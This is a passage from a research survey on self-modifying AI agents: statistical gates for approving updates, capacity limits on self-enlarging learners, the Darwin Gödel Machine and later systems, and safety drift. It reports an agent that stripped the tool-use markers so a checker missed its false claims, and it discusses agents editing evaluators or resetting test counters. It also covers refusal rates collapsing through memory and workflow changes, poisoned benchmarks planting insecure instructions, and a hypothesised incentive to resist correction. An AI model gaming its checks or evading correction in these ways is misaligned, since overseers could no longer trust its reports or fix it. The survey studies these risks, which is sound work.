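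Suppose the coding agent's incumbent version passes 71% of tasks, and a candidate may change the results on those tasks by up to five points on average. The gate must count all of that change as loss, which would lower the overall score by 0.71 × 5, or about 3.6 points. Repaired failures must therefore add more than 3.6 points plus a margin for measurement error. If every accepted change meets this condition with enough statistical confidence, the guaranteed gains add up over the whole history. The proof uses a union bound, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine, so the steps don't have to be independent.

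This rule blocks all further changes once an agent's pass rate is high enough. An agent that passes 96% of tasks can gain at most four points by repairing failures, but the rule requires assuming a possible loss of 4.8 points elsewhere, so no change can be approved. In this example, the highest pass rate at which a change can be approved is about 95% with perfect measurement and about 90% with a total measurement error of five points. Cai and colleagues therefore propose measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, which allows further progress.

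The paper proves that when the remaining room for improvement shrinks to a tenth of its size, any reliable gate needs, in the worst case, at least ten times as many test runs to have an even chance of approving a good change. The paper's own method then needs about a hundred times as many tasks and a hundred times as many runs of each task.

One experiment shows how a strict gate can reject good changes. A system proposed 288 changes to a program that solves data-science problems, and the gate accepted two. Later evaluations on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposals met the target, although the margins of error were wide. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 14.6 points from repaired failures in the original test, but with only 48 tasks, the lower bound was 3.8 points, below the target of 5. Further runs supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 points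 on the tasks used to check it. A company that saw only the rejections might have blamed the system for poor ideas when the problem was too little testing.

### Edits that change the tasks themselves

All these guarantees can fail under distribution shift. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that methods like those of Feng and colleagues control errors only while the data stay i.i.d. over the whole period. Feng and colleagues advise against their policies when the ranking of versions keeps changing, because old results are then poor predictors of future performance.

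A self-modifying agent can cause such a change. If the coding agent becomes better at small bug fixes, customers might start sending it whole projects. In *SEA*, an architecture that Sengupta (2026) presents in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, the gate tries to correct for this. It builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and also limits the total error budget, but it lowers each candidate's score by an estimate of how far the edit will shift the data:

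corrected lower bound = lower bound on the gain − ε × W

Here *W* measures the distance between the rewards of the two versions, and ε measures how strongly a change to the agent affects its surroundings. If the lower bound is three points, *W* is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the corrected bound is one point. If ε is really 0.4, the corrected bound for the same candidate is minus one point. The company would have to know ε before deploying the candidate, which is difficult when the effect depends on how customers react.

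Sengupta builds the gate from published results but does not prove it safe when the agent influences its own data. The gate can also accept a candidate whose corrected bound is slightly negative. If the tolerance is half a point, a hundred accepted changes could in principle lower the score by 50 points without breaking the rule.

SEA's practical results don't settle these questions. On 52 software-repair tasks, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run, and Sengupta left this gate out of the live system because it took too long.

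### Using the same test data again

A company that needs thousands of fresh tasks every night will want to reuse old ones. In the ImageNet-100 experiment, both tests drew from the same pool of 49,968 images, and many images probably appeared in both. The error calculation was still valid because the researchers froze each candidate before drawing a new random sample from the pool.

But the guarantee then covers accuracy only on that pool, not on new images. A candidate that had memorised the answer to every image in the pool would count as a real improvement, even if it had learned nothing useful. Similarly, testing the coding agent on random draws from the same 500 tasks would certify improvement only on those tasks. An agent that sees every test result can gradually learn which changes raise its score.

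To correct for reuse, TRUST requires more evidence when a task has appeared before. The correction relies on the assumption that earlier exposure makes a bad candidate look better by at most a set amount, which was two points in the main experiment. Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right amount from data. In one setting, the share of useless changes was 23.33% with no correction, 10% with the standard correction and zero with a correction three times as large.

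*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, a method that uses the same evaluation set for a whole history of changes. It is still meant to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that every accepted change improves performance on the wider population of tasks. If its conditions hold in practice, the company could avoid much of the cost of collecting new tasks.

### Certifying a model or a training procedure

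When the gate tests tonight's candidate on thousands of tasks, it certifies only that set of weights, not the fine-tuning script that produced them. The same script might produce a worse candidate if run with a different seed, as the repeated training of BERT showed.

To certify a change to the script, the company must train with the old and new scripts under many seeds and compare the results. Each training run counts as one observation, however many tasks the company uses to score it. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would need about 92,000 pairs of training runs to detect a two-point improvement in the average score at the tenth test. If results vary little between seeds, a test that accounts for the low variance needs far fewer pairs, but each pair still means training twice.

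*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) shows why repetition matters. An earlier test of one of its edits used eight seeds for each task, and almost all the variation in the differences between tasks was noise. With 48 seeds per task, the edited agent completed 45.2% of its episodes and the unchanged agent 41.6%. The researchers had fixed this test in advance, along with tests for edits that did not yet exist, and used a union bound to limit the plan's total error rate to 10.2%.

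For nightly fine-tuning, the company can avoid much of this burden by certifying every new set of weights separately. The script then doesn't have to work reliably, because bad weights will fail certification. But the agent may adopt a worse script after one lucky night. Certification would still keep its weights from deteriorating, but fewer and fewer of its later candidates would pass.

### What the test cannot see

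The statistical gate relies on a verifier that the agent can't rewrite. If the agent edits the counting program to record crashed tasks as passes, running more test tasks will only strengthen the evidence for candidates that crash. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an error budget can't correct for a changed evaluator, contaminated data or a badly chosen objective.

The record of past tests also needs protection. If the agent could reset the test number to 1 every night, each candidate would be allowed a 1 in 40 chance of false acceptance. After 100 worthless candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be as high as 92% if the tests were independent, although the gate's records would show only 2.5% used.

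*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps its safeguards in parts the agent can't modify. These include isolated environments for running code, limits on network access, and a scan for attempts to cheat the evaluation. But any mistakes in a permanently fixed verifier will persist. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) therefore allows edits to the local evaluator, but only when its results differ from those of the real-world evaluator. This is reasonable if the agent can't influence the real-world results. However, the old statistical guarantee does not automatically carry over to the new evaluator, because the standard for "better" has changed.

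Even a correct verifier with plenty of fresh data may miss a rare disaster. Suppose a candidate solves two percentage points more tasks but deletes a customer's archive once in 10,000 tasks. In a test with 92,000 tasks, this would happen about nine times. If each deletion counts as one failed task, the deletions lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points, and the gate accepts the candidate. The company could also reject any candidate that deletes an archive in the test. That rule would catch this candidate almost every time, but it would rarely catch one that deletes an archive once in ten million tasks.

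### Why acceptances can dry up

If the allowance for false acceptance shrinks with each test, acceptance can eventually become impossible. Suppose each test has ten tasks, and either the candidate or the incumbent wins each one. A candidate only as good as the incumbent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. With a total budget of 5%, the allowance falls to 1 in 1,120 by the seventh test, so from then on even a candidate that wins every task cannot be accepted.

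With more tasks, the decline is gradual. Wu and colleagues consider a candidate that wins 55% of the time and a limit of 512 tasks. The best possible test would have a 62% chance of accepting it at the first test, 15% at the tenth and 4% at the fortieth. They prove that if the tests have a fixed limit on this kind of evidence and their allowances add up to a finite budget, the expected number of acceptances is finite even if the agent proposes improvements forever.

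The company can avoid this result by making later tests larger. The billionth test needs fewer than four times as many pairs as the tenth to detect the same improvement. The company could also start a new 5% budget every year, but the total allowed risk would then reach 50% after ten years.

A larger test can't help if no large improvements remain. An agent that passes 71% of tasks can make at most 14 real improvements of two points each before it nears 100%. At the tenth test, detecting an improvement of 0.2 points takes about 9 million pairs under Hoeffding's inequality. A billion accepted improvements would have to be far too small for any test to detect.

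A system that rewrites itself a billion times under a fixed objective would therefore have to make mostly neutral changes, such as reorganising its code. A gate that requires measured improvement will reject nearly all of these, but allowing small losses risks gradual decline. The company could accept a neutral code change if there is a proof that the new program always gives the same output as the old one, which would use none of the error budget. This is seldom possible for the part of the agent that learns, because retrained weights rarely give exactly the same outputs.

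## Learners that enlarge what they can represent

So far the coding agent has retrained a network of fixed size, but it could also edit its fine-tuning script to add layers, so that its successors could learn patterns that no setting of the old weights could express. Such an edit usually improves the fit to the training data, but a more flexible learner needs more examples before a good fit is evidence that it will do well on new data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), which first appeared in 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, examines this conflict. Its main theorem describes when a self-modifying learner keeps or loses a standard guarantee from learning theory.

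### Learnability and capacity

A classifier labels each example "yes" or "no", and its true error is the share of new examples that it would get wrong. A family of classifiers is *learnable* if some number of random examples is enough to find, with high probability, a member whose true error is close to the best in the family. The number may depend on the closeness and probability required, but the same number must be enough for every source of data, so the guarantee is called distribution-free.

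The guarantee holds for any source of examples, but the examples must be i.i.d., so it doesn't hold if the source changes. It also compares the learner only with others in its family. For example, a family containing only "always yes" and "always no" is very easy to learn, but even its best member may be wrong half the time.

The number of examples depends on the family's capacity. The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a polynomial classifier whose degree can rise with each self-edit. With a single input *x*, a classifier of degree *k* answers "yes" wherever

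a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖxᵏ > 0

A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. Lines can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points "yes, no, yes". A polynomial of degree *k* crosses zero at most *k* times, so the VC dimension is *k* + 1.

For a family with VC dimension *K*, the gap between true error and error on *n* random examples is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than about

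c√((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

for every classifier in the family at once. The constant *c* does not depend on the source of the data. If the gap is at most five percentage points, the classifier with the lowest training error is at most ten points worse than the best one, because its own error may look five points too low and the best one's five points too high. The table gives the number of examples needed for a five-point gap with *c* = 1 and δ = 5%. Another value of *c* would multiply every row by the same factor.

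| Degree | VC dimension | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 3,600 |
| 30 | 31 | 13,600 |
| 100 | 101 | 41,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 402,000 |

### Everything the agent could become

A self-modifying agent can move from one family of predictors to another, so the capacity of its present family does not determine whether the distribution-free guarantee still holds. The theorem concerns the *reachable set*, which contains every predictor in every family the agent could reach through edits its own rule would accept. The guarantee still holds if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. For example, the reachable set has VC dimension 31 if the agent can never go above degree 30, and infinite VC dimension if nothing limits the degree.

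Limiting each family separately would not be enough. An agent could split a huge family into families of one classifier each, then move to whichever fits its data best. Each has a VC dimension of zero, but picking among them after seeing the data carries the same risk as learning from the huge family directly. The 2025 version states the condition as a common limit on each reachable family, though its proof assumes that a single family of limited capacity contains them all.

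With that assumption, one direction of the proof is short. The bound holds at once for every predictor in the reachable set, so it holds for the one the agent ends up with, whatever edits it made along the way. For polynomials up to degree 30, the 13,600 examples are enough whether the agent edits itself once or thirty times.

For the other direction, suppose the degree has no limit and the agent has 500 examples. It can reach degree 999, where every labelling of 1,000 chosen points has a polynomial that fits it. Let the source draw from these points at random, each with a fixed label that the agent doesn't know. After 500 draws, about 61% of the points have not come up. Averaged over all possible labellings, the agent gets half of those wrong, so for at least one labelling its expected error is 30% or more, while some polynomial in its family makes no errors. Collecting 5,000 examples doesn't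 help, because the same argument works with 10,000 points and degree 9,999. So no fixed number of examples can guarantee a low error when the degree has no limit.

### A series of apparent improvements

Every polynomial of degree *k* is also a polynomial of degree *k* + 1 whose last coefficient is zero. Raising the degree therefore never makes the best fit to the training data worse, and usually makes it better. With 150 examples at different points, a polynomial of degree 149 can match every label, including the mistaken ones. An agent that judges itself by training error will accept every increase in degree.

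Meanwhile, the guarantee weakens as the degree rises. With 13,600 examples, it limits the gap between training error and true error to 5 percentage points at degree 30, 27 at degree 1,000 and 86 at degree 10,000. At slightly higher degrees, the limit exceeds 100 points and so rules out nothing.

Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension. Their agent makes an edit only after proving that the edit will immediately raise its utility, much as a Gödel machine would. This requirement does not protect it here, because the agent can calculate its fit to the data it already has and so can easily prove that an edit improves that fit.

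Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will go on enlarging themselves for ever. This result requires that an edit always be available that raises the capacity by at least one and still fits the current data. It also requires a utility function that includes a bonus for capacity itself, and it depends mostly on this bonus, which rewards the agent for growing. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that their main theorem needs no such bonus, because any rule that permits unlimited growth loses the guarantee. But without the bonus, the theorem shows only that the agent could grow without limit. Whether the agent would do so depends on what it is rewarded for, and an agent scored on fresh tasks has much less reason to grow.

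### A gate with two conditions

To prevent unlimited growth, Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a candidate only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Its error on a separate validation set is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. It belongs to a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most *K*.

Here ε is the maximum gap between validation error and true error for that family, and τ is a margin chosen by the designers. If the bound holds, the candidate's true error is at most ε above its validation error and the incumbent's is at most ε below its own, so the candidate's true error is at least τ lower than the incumbent's.

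The gate's most useful feature is that it can reuse the same validation set for any number of edits, because its bound covers every candidate that the cap allows. The gates in the previous section have to divide an error budget among their tests. The argument holds only if the designers fix the cap and the margins before anyone looks at the validation data.

The drawback is a very demanding test. With 10,000 validation examples, a cap of 31 and *c* = 1, ε is 5.8 points, so a candidate has to perform at least 13.7 points better on the validation examples to establish a real improvement of two points.

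The 2025 version also claims that, with the gate, the final predictor will be nearly as good as the best one under the cap. This doesn't follow from the proof, which compares the final predictor only with others in the family the agent has reached. If the validation set is too small, the gate may reject every edit and leave the agent at degree 0, even if degree 5 would have been far better.

Wang and colleagues suggest letting the cap rise as data accumulate. If the cap were the square root of the number of examples, it would rise from 100 with 10,000 examples to 1,000 with a million, while the gap would shrink from about 10 points to 3. The learner could keep growing as long as its data grew faster.

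### The polynomial experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the gate on artificial data with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 1,000 test examples. They flipped 35% of the labels at random, which gave the classifier plenty of noise to memorise. At each step the agent proposed raising the degree by one, up to 30, and they repeated the experiment with five seeds. The two-part gate accepted a few early edits and then stopped. A rule that accepted any increase in degree that did not raise the training loss kept accepting them, and its error on the test examples got worse.

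This illustrates overfitting clearly but is a weak test of the gate. The cap was 31, which is the VC dimension of a degree-30 polynomial in one input. If the researchers measured capacity that way, the cap never excluded anything and all the rejections came from the validation test.

The validation test did not have the theorem's guarantee either. The researchers set a constant in the bound to 0.10. If this is the *c* of the formula, ε was at most about 7.5 percentage points. The bound is supposed to hold for all the classifiers at once with 95% confidence, but with only 60 examples, the measured error of even one classifier with a true error of 40% would be off by more than 7.5 points almost a quarter of the time. With *c* = 1, ε would have been 75 points and the gate could not have accepted any edit.

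A second experiment kept the family fixed and limited the amount of training. It relies on a separate theorem that assumes a smooth loss. The theorem bounds the expected gap between training and test loss by a constant times the sum of the step sizes, divided by the number of examples. One policy stopped training when the step sizes summed to 2.5, and the other continued for 50,000 steps. The experiment tests early stopping and doesn't show what happens when capacity grows.

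### Large networks that learn anyway

Classical bounds of this kind are nearly useless for modern neural networks. For one common type of network with *W* weights, the VC dimension is at most a constant times *W* log *W*. If the network has a billion weights and all constants are set to 1, this limit is about 20 billion, and a five-point gap would take about 8 trillion examples. To get the same gap from the coding agent's 10,000 tasks a night, the company would have to limit the agent to fewer than ten weights.

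Yet large networks often do well on new data. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT each had over 100 million weights and learned the task from fewer than 400,000 examples, but all of them did well on new examples from the familiar source. The theorem allows this because it is about the worst case. For any learner with unlimited capacity and any number of examples, there is some source of data on which the learner will do badly, but the company's tasks may be nothing like that source.

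A learner can also keep a weaker guarantee without any cap. Structural risk minimisation, a standard method, adds a penalty for capacity to the training error, so the learner raises the degree only if the error falls by more than the penalty grows. The number of examples it needs then depends on how complex the best predictor is, so nobody knows the number in advance. The guarantee is no longer uniform, but the number is finite for any particular polynomial.

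Wang and colleagues accept that a single oversized model may generalise well, but argue that an agent which keeps enlarging itself accumulates risk that "no implicit bias can reliably rescue". They may be right, but they offer no theorem or experiment about large networks to support this. A simpler defence is for the company to test a frozen candidate on fresh tasks, which is valid whatever the candidate's capacity. A cap on capacity matters most when the company has to rely on training data or reuse an old validation set.

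### Can the agent still be corrected?

In a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin apply the theorem to safety. They argue that a self-modifying agent must behave well now and that its developers must also be able to correct it later. They call an agent *teachable* if, after any permitted series of self-modifications, it can still absorb corrections, revised constraints and new goals.

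Suppose the company gives the agent 200 corrections, and the family of rules the agent can represent includes every possible labelling of 1,000 situations. The agent can then obey all 200 corrections as special cases and do anything in the other 800 situations. The theorem therefore rules out a distribution-free guarantee that the corrections will carry over to new cases. Wang and colleagues go further and write that an agent whose capacity outgrows the supply of corrections enters a regime where feedback is "statistically exhausted". But a large network may well generalise from 200 corrections, as large networks often do from other data.

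They also warn about agents that shrink what they can represent, for example by discarding concepts such as consent or deception because these don't help to earn rewards. An agent like that would be hard to correct, but the main theorem doesn't reveal the problem. The guarantee still holds because a smaller family of predictors has a smaller capacity, but it only ensures that the agent learns something close to the best predictor left in the family.

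Another result in the 2025 paper comes closer. It concerns a learner that has to find a cut-off among the whole numbers, answering "yes" above it and "no" otherwise. The family of all such cut-off rules has a VC dimension of only 1. If the learner moves to a machine with ten bits of lasting memory, it can store at most 1,024 different predictors, and for some cut-off and some source of examples, every one of them will be wrong half the time. This edit destroys the ability to learn without increasing capacity, which contradicts the paper's summary, where the same capacity criterion applies to changes of machine as to every other edit.

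The position paper's least supported claim is that agents may have an incentive to make themselves less teachable, since corrections can reduce the rewards they expect. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the theorem does not address it.

The researchers describe their experiments as a toy illustration. The experiments don't test the theorem because they keep the family of models fixed. A model trained past a set limit was almost as accurate as one that stopped there (91.5% compared with 91.7%), but its average gap between test loss and training loss was larger (0.058 compared with 0.030). The researchers then gave both models the same small set of corrections. Accuracy on similar new cases rose by 0.50 points (spread 0.39) for the model that had stopped at the limit and 0.44 points (spread 0.33) for the other. The 0.06-point difference would hardly matter to the company.

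The proposed measure of teachability is useful even without the theorem. The company could train every candidate briefly on the same batch of corrections and measure how much its behaviour improves on unseen related cases. A gate outside the agent's control could then reject any candidate that improves much less than the incumbent did, even if it passes more tasks.

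## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and are judged by benchmarks

Several research groups have built coding agents that rewrite their own code, and have recorded the effects of dozens of successive self-edits. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes one of the best documented of these agents. It rewrites its code and then tests the new agent on programming tasks, whereas the original Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it.

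### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with a single agent, made up of a language model and a small Python program around it. The program gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change, but the agent can rewrite the program, including its prompts, tools and workflow. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
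2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, it attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt another 140.
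5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

This gate is very lenient, because an agent can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. A high score only makes an agent more likely to become a parent itself. If an agent passes a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

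1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

For example, an agent that passes half its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 for an agent that passes only 20% but has no children. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker agents it has barely explored. This seems to have helped, since the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored worse than their parents.

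### How large were the gains?

After 80 iterations, the best agent passed 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

Part of the Polyglot gain was luck. Those scores came from 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on the full benchmark, the first scored 14.2% and the best 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce such a drop. If ten agents each independently had a 30% chance of passing any task, the best of them would typically score about 40% on 50 tasks. A statistical gate would guard against this, but SWE-bench costs about $6 per task, so the 92,000 pairs needed to detect a two-point improvement at the tenth test would cost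 over a million dollars.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers also ran versions without them:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third version, the agent that writes the edits never improves, yet the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points. Self-improvement in the strict sense therefore accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points. It may account for less, because the full run cost about twice as much, and some of those 11 points could come from the extra computation.

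The archive mattered more, because nearly half the rewrites broke the agent. Only 51% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. If every rewrite had to succeed, the chance of getting through 80 of them at that rate would be less than 1 in 10²³. Yudkowsky worried about far smaller risks than this, but here the failures did no lasting damage, because ten tasks were enough to detect a broken agent and its parent was still in the archive. This protection doesn't extend to failures that the tasks can't detect.

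### What could have been predicted?

Someone who had seen a few runs could have roughly predicted the average gain. Three runs on Polyglot reached a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The bell-curve formula used for the coding agent's eleventh run gives a 95% interval of 40.7 ± 11.4, or about 29% to 52%, for a fourth run. The interval is wide mainly because three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread across runs for SWE-bench, where ten runs would cost about $220,000.

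The forecast would also apply only to agents using the same language model. When the researchers replaced the best SWE-bench agent's model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with that model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The best Polyglot agent transferred much less well, beating the first agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points when two Claude models replaced o3-mini. The researchers count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot gains are so small that they are weak evidence.

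A software engineer could probably have guessed the kinds of edits the system would make. It learned to view files by line and to replace part of a file without rewriting the rest. It also began making several attempts at each task and having a model choose the best one. Predicting the effect of a particular edit would have been much harder, because different implementations of the same feature led to very different scores.

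Invariants could have been guaranteed in advance only for the parts the agent could not edit, including the model's weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the benchmark. Every agent also ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with a strict time limit. But nothing in the loop checked whether the agents still refused harmful requests or wrote secure code. The researchers acknowledge that optimising for a benchmark could introduce vulnerabilities, although they found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

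Ordinary software tests may not detect such changes. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and others (2026) on revisions to a small coding agent. The tests that came with the agent's code rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour. Specially designed tests rejected 59.9% of those revisions, but also 4.0% of the revisions that left its behaviour the same.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is much easier to study than the company's coding agent because parts of it are fixed. Its weights are frozen, so its randomness comes largely from the words the models sample and not from training. Its scores are comparable because the benchmark never changes. The 80 iterations are therefore weak evidence about an agent that retrains its weights every night, and even weaker evidence about one that can edit its tests. The researchers suggest that future versions could rewrite their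 own training scripts, but have not tested this.

### Later self-rewriting agents

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system from the same year, the best version so far always writes the next edit. According to Pu and colleagues, its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 self-edits, at a cost of about $7,000. The experiment had no comparison with a fixed editor, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the agent getting better at improving itself.

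The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and others (2025), addresses a weakness in how the Darwin version chooses parents. A high-scoring agent may have worse descendants than a mediocre one. The Huxley version therefore rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. For example, it would rank an agent that scores 30% and has descendants scoring 35% and 50% above an agent that scores 40% and has descendants scoring 38% and 36%.

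Its designers prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel machine does. The theorem doesn't remove the problem of prediction, because the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, and the system has to estimate it from those it has already produced.

Hyperagents, a system from 2026, gives the agent more to edit. Its "meta-agent" can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. In one experiment, the researchers ran the system for 100 iterations and compared it with a version whose meta-agent stayed fixed. The agent still cannot edit the Darwin version's archive, so Hyperagents comes closer to the recursive self-improvement that Pu and colleagues define.

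### Raising the score without fixing the fault

An agent selected for its score may raise it in ways its designers did not intend. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 is given the hidden tests for a failed task when it proposes an improvement, so it could suggest adding the answers to the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. Tests on other tasks support their finding. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%, although Polyglot was not used during its evolution.

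In a separate experiment, an agent did cheat, according to Sakana AI, the company where several of the researchers worked. The researchers wanted the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests. A checking program detected false claims using markers that the agent's code produced when it used a tool. One agent removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker then found no false claims and gave the agent a high score, even though the problem remained.

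The agent could edit the checker's input, so it did not need to edit the checker itself. Protecting a checker is therefore not enough if the agent produces the evidence it uses. In the company's case, the program that counts passed tasks could be protected and still give the wrong count if it relied on a log the agent writes. The company would need to record the results from outside the agent, for instance by running the tests itself.

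A benchmark can also make an agent worse without any cheating. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) added poisoned tasks to the benchmark used by Hyperagents. The tasks involved websites whose identity could not be confirmed in the usual way. In response, the meta-agent added a permanent instruction to skip the identity check, which makes it easier for an attacker to impersonate a website. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They continued to do so even after further evolution on a clean benchmark, presumably because nothing in that benchmark penalised the instruction.

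### Does safety drift as agents update themselves?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safety changes when agents improve themselves for other purposes. They tested agents that updated their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and called the harmful results "misevolution".

In a test of self-modification through weight updates, two language models with 7 billion parameters invented coding problems and learned by solving them. Both models gradually became less likely to respond safely to harmful requests, as measured every 10 steps over 200 training steps, even though the self-generated training data contained no explicitly harmful material. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one such model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

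Memory had a much larger effect in one coding agent. Over three rounds on SWE-bench, the agent summarised its past attempts into strategies for later tasks, while its weights stayed the same. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

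Researchers gave a simulated customer-service agent 100 rounds of requests and tested it with 10 queries every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. Someone extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have predicted no change. This was a single simulated history with only 10 queries per test, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen but not how often.

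An automatic search spent 20 iterations improving a workflow of model calls for solving programming problems. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow made three attempts and chose the best. This looked harmless, but the choosing step preferred more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous in harmful tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine discovered much the same technique, and its benchmark score alone would not have shown whether it had a similar side effect.

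The results for tools are less informative about drift. Across eight language models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases when they created a tool for one task and then reused it, or a similar process, in a security-sensitive task. This is a serious weakness, but each case had only two tasks, so the results don't show whether the problem grows with further updates.

Self-improvement can make agents more cautious as well as less. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and others (2026) with a web-browsing agent that had fixed weights and a growing memory. Memories of completed tasks made the agent more likely to act unsafely, while memories of refusals made it less likely to do so but also led it to refuse legitimate requests. Whether the agent became more or less cautious therefore depended on which experiences it kept, and the company could control that by fixing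 the rule for what goes into memory.

### A drift measure that levels off

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring pattern. A language model with 8 billion parameters worked on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering, with up to 20 cycles of improvement each. A "Goal Drift Index" measured how much the output had changed in meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The index rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles, at about 0.35 for coding and mathematics and 0.38 to 0.40 for truthfulness. Scores meanwhile rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness.

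This is weak evidence that drift stops by itself. A run was supposed to end if its index went above 0.44, so tasks with large drift would drop out of the later cycles. The average would then look stable even if drift was still growing in those tasks. It is also unclear how many tasks the later averages include. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It also reports 3,780 cycles, which is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks and would mean that no run ended early.

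The index also measures change, not harm. A corrected answer counts as drift, while one false sentence added to a long answer may hardly affect the index. Direct checks found no broken constraints in coding or mathematics but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, 91 of which were fabrications. Results also differed widely between tasks, which the average did not show. Of the 170 times a later cycle undid an earlier gain, 117 were in a single task.

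Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, found a decline that the usual measures did not reveal. They had the Darwin Gödel Machine and two other self-improving systems learn Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. All three showed the usual signs of progress, in that they accumulated material from experience, changed their behaviour when they used it, and scored higher. But after the Darwin system passed the researchers' checkpoint for a real ability, its later versions mishandled board positions that earlier versions had handled correctly, and they mastered no new ones. The pass rate of another system, Reflexion, rose only because more of its moves were legal.

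### What short sequences can't show

In these experiments, drift accumulated in the models that retrained themselves, appeared suddenly in the customer-service agent, and levelled off in Sahoo and colleagues' index. The differences may come from the systems, the measures or the number of updates, but most of the sequences are too short to determine which.

Shao and colleagues measured the coding agent's refusal rate only twice, before and after three rounds, and it fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Two measurements aren't enough to determine how the rate would change in later rounds. If it lost the same number of points every round, it would reach zero after four more. If it kept the same fraction each round, it would still be about 7% after ten more. It might also have reached its lowest level already, or start to recover.

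Longer records would still miss rare events. If a change like the customer-service agent's refund rule happened about once in a thousand updates, a record of 100 updates would probably not include one.

Researchers also need to separate drift from noise, since an agent that never updates can score differently from one run to the next. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) proposes running a copy of the agent that faces the same tasks without updating itself. The researchers establish an ability, let the agent make three updates on unrelated matters, and then retest the ability. Any loss that also occurs in the copy doesn't count as drift. If a coding agent's pass rate fell by six points over a month and the copy's fell by four because the tasks had become harder, only two points would be due to the updates.

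### When the tests change as well

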